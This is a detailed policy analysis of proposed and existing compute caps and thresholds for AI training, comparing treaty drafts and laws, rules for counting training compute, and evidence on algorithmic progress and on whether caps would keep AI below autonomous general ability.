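Governments would have to keep lowering any of these caps as algorithms improved. MIRI cites a trend in which the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If that trend lasted for 20 years, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in five minutes.

Miotti's treaty would have governments meet at least once a year to review the limit. In an emergency, MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

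Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a way to choose the new figure. Regulators would give models a broad set of tests and watch for a model that matched an earlier one's performance with less compute. If a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP did as well as an older one that took 10^25, regulators could lower a cap of 10^25 by the same factor of five. The method needs a wide safety margin because tests of AI are imprecise, and it detects a better algorithm only after somebody has used it.

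Deciding when to raise or remove a cap is harder than applying one, because officials can count operations but have no similar measure of when lifting the cap is safe. Scher and colleagues would wait until alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has had several years of success and there is an established consensus that its methods work.

Finke reviewed treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. A fixed expiry date would be easy to verify. But developers who expected the cap to lapse could prepare in the meantime for a burst of training. A panel of experts might judge the risk more accurately, though governments could disagree with it and resent losing control of the decision. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions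 for safe development. In his model, governments would then raise the limit in steps.

### Compute thresholds in existing law

Existing laws use compute to select models for closer attention. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a law meant to reduce AI risks has to identify the most dangerous models.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties took effect in August 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the Commission can update the threshold without full approval from the European Parliament.

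In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the order also imposed reporting duties on data centres with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s. Aguirre later proposed the same rate as an absolute limit on running an AI system. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

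California and New York then adopted the 10^26 figure in their laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish information about their most powerful models and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar aims and is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Proposal or law | Prohibited above | Approval or licence needed from | Other duties from |
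|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | – | 10^21 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path*, as Koopmanschap and Barten list it | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP in the survey; only an example in the original | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | – |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s | Depends on risk tier | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s |
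| EU AI Act | – | – | 10^25 FLOP |
| US executive order, 2023 (rescinded) | – | – | 10^26 operations; 10^20 FLOP/s for data centres |
| California SB 53 | – | – | 10^26 operations |
| New York RAISE Act | – | – | 10^26 operations |

None of the laws in the table makes it illegal to train a model because of its size. MIRI's proposed cap is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. A reader of MIRI's post warned that officials might dismiss the proposal because current rules don't treat models of that size as advanced. The reader also suspected that legislators had based their thresholds on political feasibility rather than safety analysis, and MIRI agreed in its reply.

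The choice between the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American threshold of 10^26 also affects how expensive a training run must be before it is covered, and so how many companies are regulated. When Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the two, a run at the European threshold cost roughly $10 million and one at the American threshold roughly $100 million. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) predicted that the European Union would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. Developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement. That figure counts models rather than companies, so it supports his prediction only loosely.

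Legal thresholds go out of date for the same reason as caps, as Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns. When a reporting law's threshold is out of date, some capable models escape scrutiny until officials revise it.

Reporting laws can still help prepare for a cap, because developers and regulators have to agree on what counts towards a model's total compute. California's law, for example, counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

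## How the computation behind a model is counted

Aguirre expects that compute can be counted "with relatively little ambiguity once good rules for doing so are developed", which is fair for a single training run on human-written text. But developers increasingly build models using other models, and existing counting rules differ on how much of the earlier models' computation to include.

### From parameters and tokens to a total

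Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights that training adjusts are also known as parameters. To process one token, a model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass. During training, a backward pass then works out how to change each parameter, which takes about four more. For P parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore:

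FLOP ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for counting compute under the EU's AI Act. In one example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P must be the number used per token.

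Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they achieved. For a model that took 370,000 H100-hours, the Commission assumes the chips achieved half their peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them may indicate false reporting.

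Suppose a company trains a model closer to Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. Training a dense model with 2 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on another 500 billion tokens of carefully chosen examples adds 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1 per cent, for a total of 6.06 × 10^26.

When the EU drafted its law, most models resembled this one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, estimates that pre-training, the first and largest stage, used 90 to 99 per cent of training compute in that period. A regulator who counted only pre-training would have missed at most a tenth of the total.

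### Four ways of drawing the boundary

Aguirre, in *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to his essay, begins with a single output of an AI system and works backwards. The output's "compute causal graph" contains every digital computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. If another AI model supplied some of the input, the graph includes the computation behind that model too, and so on back until it reaches a point where a human significantly changed the input. Where there is doubt, Aguirre would assume that a computation did have an effect. He defines three quantities from this graph:

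- Training Compute is all the computation behind a neural network, including data preparation, training and fine-tuning.
- Output Compute is all the computation behind one output, including the Training Compute of every network that contributed to it.
- Inference Compute Rate is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For one network running steadily, it is roughly the speed of the cluster.

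In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues count the computation used during training instead of tracing an output's history. They define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and they count post-training separately.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, gives narrower guidance in its *Issue Brief*. The guidance lets developers ignore discarded versions of a model and any approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. Aguirre considers it less precise than his own method and thinks it leaves out too much.

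The European Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions. The Commission says that its guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, and that since August 2026 it has had the power to fine developers who break the underlying rules.

### Models that learn from other models

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". This can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

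Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 3 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, using 9 × 10^26 FLOP. It then trains a student model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher processes the same 20 trillion tokens so that the student can copy its predictions, which takes another 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Aguirre counts the training of both models and the computation that links them, about 1.06 × 10^27 FLOP in all. His cap would therefore permit the teacher but prohibit the student, although the student is a tenth of the size and probably weaker.

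The other rules produce much lower totals. The Commission explicitly excludes the teacher's training but would probably count its forward passes, since they contributed to the student's abilities, for a total of 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, which doesn't mention distillation, the company could report only the student's own 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The highest total is 29 times the lowest.

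MIRI's definition also covers only the student's own training, which matters more under its cap of 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and be legal, even if its teacher were DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24. By Aguirre's method of counting, the same student would count as nearly five times MIRI's cap. The proposal by Scher and colleagues could still block it, because runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved techniques and inspectors could examine their training data. But someone would have to decide whether to allow distillation at all, and counting operations wouldn't settle that.

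Aguirre's rule makes more sense for a long series of models, each of which writes training data for the next, than for one student and one legal teacher, where it looks excessive. Each model in the series could use 5 × 10^26 FLOP in training and pass a narrow count, while their abilities grew well beyond what one such run could produce from human data. Under Aguirre's rule, each model's total includes the compute of its predecessors, so the third would exceed the cap. He has good reason to count this way, since he mainly wants to prevent a runaway in which AI systems improve their successors.

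Training on text written by another model raises the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that generating this synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training the model, an unusually high share. Much of the text came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Under Aguirre's proposal, Microsoft would have to add the compute behind GPT-4o to phi-4's total, but OpenAI has not published that figure.

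The Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including any text the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission does not count the computation used to train the model that wrote them. It also excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. Such data is a serious difficulty for Aguirre's rule, because anyone who collects text from the internet today will collect some that AI wrote, and a literal reading would add the training compute of every model that wrote it. A literal reading would also add the training compute of an AI assistant that wrote part of the training software, unless a human significantly changed its code.

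### Practice attempts and discarded runs

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then makes the successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts takes computation that the formula above does not include.

Suppose the company with the 2-trillion-parameter model has it generate 10 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains it on the better half. Generation takes two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Training on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer who counted only the training would miss 40 per cent of the computation.

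Aguirre would count all of it, along with the training of any separate "reward model" that scored the attempts. MIRI's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, so the attempts should count. The Commission's general principle also covers them, but the Commission specifically excludes the training of reward models. Epoch AI objects to such omissions because the quality of the scoring strongly affects what the model learns. It also cites Kimi K2, whose developers used AI to generate whole practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. A count of synthetic text may not fully capture that work.

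Developers also train many models they never release. Aguirre excludes trials that people discard "on the basis of human judgment". If a company trains ten candidates at 3 × 10^26 FLOP each and an engineer picks one, the model's Training Compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If a program instead picks the candidate with the highest test score, all ten belong in the causal graph, because a different result for any of them could have changed the winner. The total is then 3 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the cap, even though the model is the same. The company could avoid the higher count by having an employee confirm the program's choice, and an inspector would have to decide whether the employee had exercised judgement.

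The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions of a model because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. The Commission also excludes experiments that improve a model only through the lessons people draw from them. MIRI is stricter. It counts a large-scale automated search for the best training settings as a training run if the search updates a model's parameters. A search with a hundred trials of 2 × 10^22 FLOP each could therefore exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, although each trial uses only a fiftieth of that amount.

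### Building on somebody else's weights

When a developer starts from a model another company released, Aguirre adds the new computation to the original model's total. The European Commission does the same when developers reuse or merge existing weights. This is easy if the first company has published its figure, but many have not. Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates for only some of the notable models they compared.

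MIRI's treaty instead counts only the new work toward its post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model. It then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1-Zero, which Epoch AI says took a fifth as much compute again, or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Repeating that second step would take about six times the compute MIRI's limit allows. Aguirre's rule would count both steps, but their total of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP is less than half a per cent of his cap.

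R1-Zero is also a good argument for a separate limit. Its score on a demanding mathematics competition rose from 10 per cent before reinforcement learning to 71 per cent afterwards. If every operation were counted equally in a single sum, this change would appear as a modest increase in compute. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that, at the leading companies, an operation used to train a model to reason probably improved it more than an extra operation of pre-training.

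MIRI's limit applies to each run separately, so a developer could follow one run of 9 × 10^22 FLOP with several more, and the draft has no explicit rule for adding them together. Each run would still need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who could refuse once they noticed the pattern.

### Precision and repeated work

The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission both count every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. Scher and colleagues would count either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. This most naturally means that a 32-bit operation counts as two and an 8-bit operation as one, so developers could not double the number of operations they are allowed by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

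Aguirre defines his quantities in "FLOP or other units" without specifying a precision, but comparisons between chips depend on it. In a footnote, he equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100 chips or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which implies that a B200 is about ten times as fast as an H100. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 is only a little over twice as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. It is roughly ten times as fast only if the B200 uses 4-bit numbers and the H100 uses 16-bit ones.

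An inspector who estimates compute from hardware could make the same mistake on a larger scale. If 100,000 H100s run for 150 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they perform about 5.2 × 10^26 operations at 16 bits, or 1.04 × 10^27 at 8 bits. Both runs use the same hardware for the same length of time, but only the 8-bit run exceeds Aguirre's cap.

Repeated calculations cause a similar discrepancy. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again when needed. Repeating the whole pass raises the number of operations per parameter per token from six to eight, an increase of a third. The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission exclude this work because it doesn't make the model more capable. MIRI's definition refers to the operations done, which would include it. Aguirre's causal graph would too, since an error in a repeated calculation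 could change the model. But he also writes that for a single network trained on human data, Training Compute is just the total that developers customarily report, which usually leaves out repeated calculations.

### One model and four totals

Suppose the company in the first example trained its 2-trillion-parameter model partly on private synthetic text. An older model of the same size, which took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, generated 50 trillion tokens, and a program kept the best fifth. The company also repeated every forward pass of the main run to save memory. The table shows what each rule would include, leaving reinforcement learning aside.

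| Work, in units of 10^26 FLOP | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | Separate limit | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Repeated forward passes | 2.00 | 2.00 | – | – |
| Writing the synthetic text | 2.00 | – | – | 2.00 |
| Training the model that wrote it | 3.00 | – | – | – |
| Total | 13.06 | 8.00 | 6.06 | 8.06 |

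Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the model is illegal by Aguirre's count and legal by the other three. Without the repeated passes, Aguirre's count would be 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which is still over the cap. MIRI's treaty sets a far lower cap, so it would prohibit the model by any of these counts.

### Limiting training or limiting outputs

In his essay, Aguirre applies a cap of 10^27 FLOP to two different quantities. In the main text, he limits "the total compute going into any AI model output", which his appendix calls Output Compute. In his risk tiers and his example of how governments might introduce the cap, he limits Training Compute.

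The two versions differ most for systems that combine several models. Three models, each independently trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, might work together on an answer. Each model would be within a limit on Training Compute, but their joint answer would have at least 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP behind it and would break a limit on Output Compute. The Frontier Model Forum would count the three models separately unless they were also trained together.

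A limit on outputs would also directly restrict how long a system could work by itself, which a limit on training does not do. Suppose an agent took 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train and runs at Aguirre's inference cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, with each step depending on the ones before. It would use the remaining 4 × 10^26 FLOP of a 10^27 limit in about 46 days. After that, it could not legally produce more output until a human significantly changed its input.

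Ordinary use would be much harder to regulate, however. If an assistant with 6 × 10^26 FLOP of compute summarised an email written by a different model of the same size, their combined compute would put the summary over the cap, and the user and the company might not know. Aguirre's summary of the plan also refers to Training Compute, so he probably intends that limit. Governments could enforce it more easily, but only the inference cap would then restrict teams of permitted models.

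### How much ambiguity remains

Even with an agreed boundary, the totals would be approximate. The Commission accepts any method that a developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent, which is reasonable for a law that decides which models need closer attention. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, however, a developer with the same margin of error could report 8 × 10^26 when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^27, which is over the cap. A treaty would have to specify whether the best estimate or the top of its error range must stay below the cap.

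Researchers face larger gaps when they try to count the compute behind other companies' models. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 61,000 H100-hours for its experiments, including failed runs and pilots, and another 3,500 for generating environments and tasks. For the closed commercial models that also generated data, it gives only a cost of about $2,800, which nobody can convert to FLOP without information from the companies that sold the service. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with DeepSeek-R1's distillation data. DeepSeek reported about 800,000 samples but not how many tokens they contained. If the average sample were 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the estimated compute would be ten times higher.

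An international agency could require developers to keep these records and settle most disputed cases by applying one rule to everyone. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition gives developers a reason to design systems that follow its wording but defeat its purpose. They also expect new training methods to appear within a year of any detailed list.

Aguirre's claim is therefore strongest for the computation done on a known cluster during a known run. Inspectors could check that total in two ways and probably agree on it to within about a third. His own rule counts much more, and it depends on where the training data came from and whether a person or a program made each choice, which the hardware does not record. A government that suspected a rival of cheating would have to trust the rival's paperwork for both, or accept a narrower count and restrict distillation and synthetic data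 separately.

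## Whether a training cap keeps AI below autonomous general ability

Even if inspectors could settle every dispute about counting compute, a training cap would fail if a developer could stay under it and still build a system that works alone, in almost any field, as well as human experts. By late 2026 the strongest models came close to this, and according to the available estimates, their training used less compute than Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a cap that worked at first would stop working unless governments lowered it or slowed the research.

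### Training compute in 2026

AI companies seldom publish training totals, so most figures are outside estimates, some little more than informed guesses. One of the largest is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, an article from The New York Times, puts its training at almost 10^27 operations, more than 50 million times as many as GPT-1 took in 2018. GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10^19, so GPT-6 Astra took at least 9 × 10^26.

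*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a statement that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. The figure covers both pre-training and reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public clues, replied that this allows for a few larger models. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less than 10^26.

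| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.6 × 10^24 | Bhatia |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Estimate by Scher and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Bhatia |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low-precision estimate |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low-precision estimate |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | At most 10^26 | Anthropic's statement |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's guess |
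| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, high-precision estimate |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 × 10^26 to 10^27 | Bhatia |

All of these models fall within Aguirre's training cap, at least if developers count compute in the customary way, but exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24. Even training GPT-3.5, an early version of which ran the first ChatGPT, took more than twice the compute MIRI would allow.

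METR, an organisation that tests leading models, measures how well they work alone by how long the same tasks would take a skilled person. In February 2026 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 14.5 hours. The previous record, set two months earlier by GPT-5.2, was 6.5 hours. If Nesov is right about the Opus models, a system that could often do nearly two working days of programming by itself was trained with less than a tenth of the compute that Aguirre would permit.

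The evidence on research work is less direct. When Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its Claude Mythos Preview model, four thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. They were a minority, and people who build a system may misjudge it.

Opus 4.6 has two of the three properties that Aguirre uses to define autonomous general AI, autonomy and generality, to a high degree. Someone could reasonably deny that it matches human experts, since it failed half of the longest tasks, but developers have since released stronger models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The premise that a cap of 10^27 FLOP would keep AI below autonomous general ability is therefore already in doubt.

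Models that would be legal under a cap of 10^25 FLOP are harder to judge, because few estimates of training compute exist for the open-weight models of 2026. By the formula for training compute, a model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over MIRI's cap but under 10^25. If GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, took a similar amount, a cap of 10^25 would allow some worrying abilities. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users.

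### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

According to Barnett's *The Closing Window*, algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. That range is too wide to plan a treaty around, partly because its two ends measure different things.

The low figure comes from 2024 work by Ho and colleagues, which Barnett cites. They collected data on how well language models built between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. They then fitted a scaling law with an extra term for time, to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. Their data were noisy, and the confidence interval for the halving time ran from about 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to a yearly fall of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold.

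The high figure comes from Scher, one of the designers of MIRI's draft treaty. He looked at how little compute later models needed to match an earlier model's benchmark score. Catching up tends to be faster than advancing the frontier, since later developers know the result is possible and can often train on text generated by the model they are copying. Unlike measures of text prediction, benchmark scores also reflect fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

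Epoch AI uses a third method. It combines its capability index with estimates of training compute, then uses statistics to infer how much of the improvement in frontier models came from compute and how much from better software.

For a cap, the speed of catching up matters more than Ho's measure, because governments need to know when somebody could reproduce an ability with compute below the limit. But the high figure may overstate how fast developers would catch up under an effective cap, because small developers would have no new large models to copy, though they could still learn from existing ones.

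Algorithmic gains may also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the improvement that Ho's method implied, which was about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together with others from the literature, these innovations accounted for a less than 100-fold improvement. Most of the remainder came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer's advantage over the older design grows as compute increases.

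A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only a factor of about 1.5 a year. If that pattern continues, developers held to small training runs would improve more slowly than those at the frontier, and a low cap would last longer than the usual figures suggest. But the study does not cover the reinforcement learning behind most reasoning models, and small models have improved a great deal since 2023.

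### How quickly the cap would have to fall

Suppose the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of k each year. An ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today will take 10^27 / k after one year and 10^27 / k² after two. To keep it out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap after t years to:

cap = 10^27 / k^t

| Yearly factor k | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
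|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^18 |

With a factor of 3, the cap after three years would still be higher than the compute used to train GPT-4. With a factor of 60, it would be slightly lower than the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay on topic for a paragraph. Governments could enforce the higher cap with roughly the same inspections as before, but not the lower one, because so many small clusters could exceed it.

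By the same arithmetic, if a dangerous system would take m times as much compute as the cap allows, the cap keeps it out of reach for log m / log k years. Suppose that full AGI, in Aguirre's sense, would take 10^28 FLOP today. His cap would then hold for about two years if k is 3 and for less than seven months if k is 60. Each further tenfold increase in the compute required would add the same amount of time again.

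These calculations treat k as constant, but there are signs that it has risen. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models predicted text after pre-training alone. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did between 2022 and that month. OpenAI's training runs also grew, so better methods explain only part of the improvement. Nesov guesses that new pre-training methods in 2026 were equivalent to about three times as much compute, on top of earlier gains. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, said that more efficient use of compute appeared to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

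### Would a cap slow the research?

A supporter of caps can reply that the formula exaggerates the problem, because researchers need compute to test new methods, and k should fall if nobody can run large experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this reply by working out how much compute past innovations had needed.

He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models whose developers had described their methods in detail. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it, and recorded the speed of the hardware. The experiments for the transformer paper used only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a machine with eight chips. Aguirre's cap for a single model is 25 million times that amount.

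Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible if each researcher or company had faced a cap on either total operations or hardware speed. Even a cap on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a hardware cap of eight H100 chips. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

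Both limits are much stricter than any in Aguirre's plan or MIRI's. A training cap applies to one model at a time, whereas Barnett's budget covers all the compute a researcher uses over a period. Under Aguirre's cap, a company could run thousands of experiments, each using 0.1% of the limit. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would examine any run above 10^22 FLOP, but at least half of the innovations in the study needed less than that in total.

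Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Several of these are faster ways of doing exactly the same arithmetic, so researchers can check them without training a full model, though they need a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. Such methods do little to weaken a cap stated in FLOP because the number of useful operations stays the same, but they would help someone with a small hidden cluster finish a prohibited run sooner.

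Caps may be more effective in the future than they would have been in the past. Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that took negligible compute. The speed of the hardware used roughly doubled each year. If those trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP of experiments and about 1,000 H100s. Limits on research at that scale could begin to slow progress, though researchers with less compute would presumably learn to use it more efficiently.

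His totals leave out failed experiments, which could be most of the work, and later tests of whether a method still helps in large models, so they understate how much compute innovation took. But he also left out reinforcement learning and other post-training methods, which have often needed less compute to develop, and this has the opposite effect. On balance, the study is good evidence that a cap high enough to permit today's products would leave most of the research untouched, but weaker evidence that a cap near 10^22 would.

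### Restricting research as well

MIRI concludes that governments would have to restrict some research directly. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett says such restrictions would probably be necessary if governments wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. He would aim them at work that makes AI more capable in general, or that lets developers train one model across many scattered clusters. Research on narrow and safe systems could continue.

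The line between the two is hard to draw. A better method of adjusting weights could improve a program for reading X-rays as much as a general-purpose agent, and a researcher may not know in advance how widely a method will apply. If officials drew the line narrowly, researchers could keep weakening the cap, but a broad line would cover much of computer science. A ban on publishing would also meet free-speech objections in many countries.

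Enforcement would rely on watching people instead of chips. Barnett suggests that inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He thinks the number of people who can advance the frontier is still fairly small, so other governments might notice if a state recruited many of them into a secret programme. But researchers could move to countries that refused to cooperate, and even states with nothing to hide might keep foreign inspectors out of classified laboratories.

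AI that can do research would undermine the whole approach, because a government could then run a secret programme with chips and very few scientists. The timing looks bad, since by 2026 the leading companies were trying to automate their own research, and MIRI's plan depends on governments acting before the companies succeed.

Other advocates of slowing AI worry about methods that developers discover but cannot yet use. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that companies would still have a reason to seek better algorithms under a limit on their models, and that somebody could leak or steal the results. A company could also apply several years of improvements at once if governments relaxed the limit or if it broke the limit itself. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, two years of unused progress would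 make a company's first illegal run equivalent to one nine times as large. Larsen and his co-authors would therefore limit research on pre-training algorithms too, but they prefer a limit on models alone to no limit.

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach. As backslashN describes it, developers could safely publish their algorithms because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Publication would remove the need to watch researchers and keep any one country from gaining a secret lead. It would also make the compute requirement fall faster for everyone, including anyone with an undeclared cluster. backslashN came to doubt the plan because Anthropic's low training totals suggest that a secret project would need less hardware than the plan's designers assumed.

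Restrictions on research would also block some improvements that make existing AI cheaper and more useful, while compute caps would mostly allow them. Barnett acknowledges in a study of innovations that limits would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks. Governments that rate those risks lower than MIRI does would find it hard to justify interviewing scientists about their ideas.

### Compute as a stand-in for ability

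Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known defence of compute thresholds in 2024, arguing that training compute is the best single measure for deciding which general-purpose models need attention. Compute tends to rise with ability and therefore with risk. Developers can estimate it before training, it costs little to calculate, and outsiders can check it. Tests of dangerous abilities have few of these advantages.

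But Heim and Koessler were defending thresholds as a first filter. They would use compute to select models for closer examination, but not as the sole basis for deciding what a developer must do about the risks. Mistakes do little harm in such a system. A filter that catches a harmless model wastes some of the developer's time on tests, whereas a cap that catches the same model prohibits anyone from building it. A cap also has no later stage of examination to catch a dangerous model that stays under the limit.

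In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker called even the milder use of thresholds, as governments were then applying them, shortsighted and likely to fail. Her main objection was that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She gave the example of Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023, which much smaller models such as Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year.

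Both developers published the figures needed for a rough estimate of training compute. Falcon has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The small Llama model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's cap would have prohibited Falcon but permitted the small Llama model, even though the Llama model is stronger.

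Grok 4 is a more recent example of the same pattern at the frontier. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not consider it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspected that xAI lacked the better methods its competitors had found.

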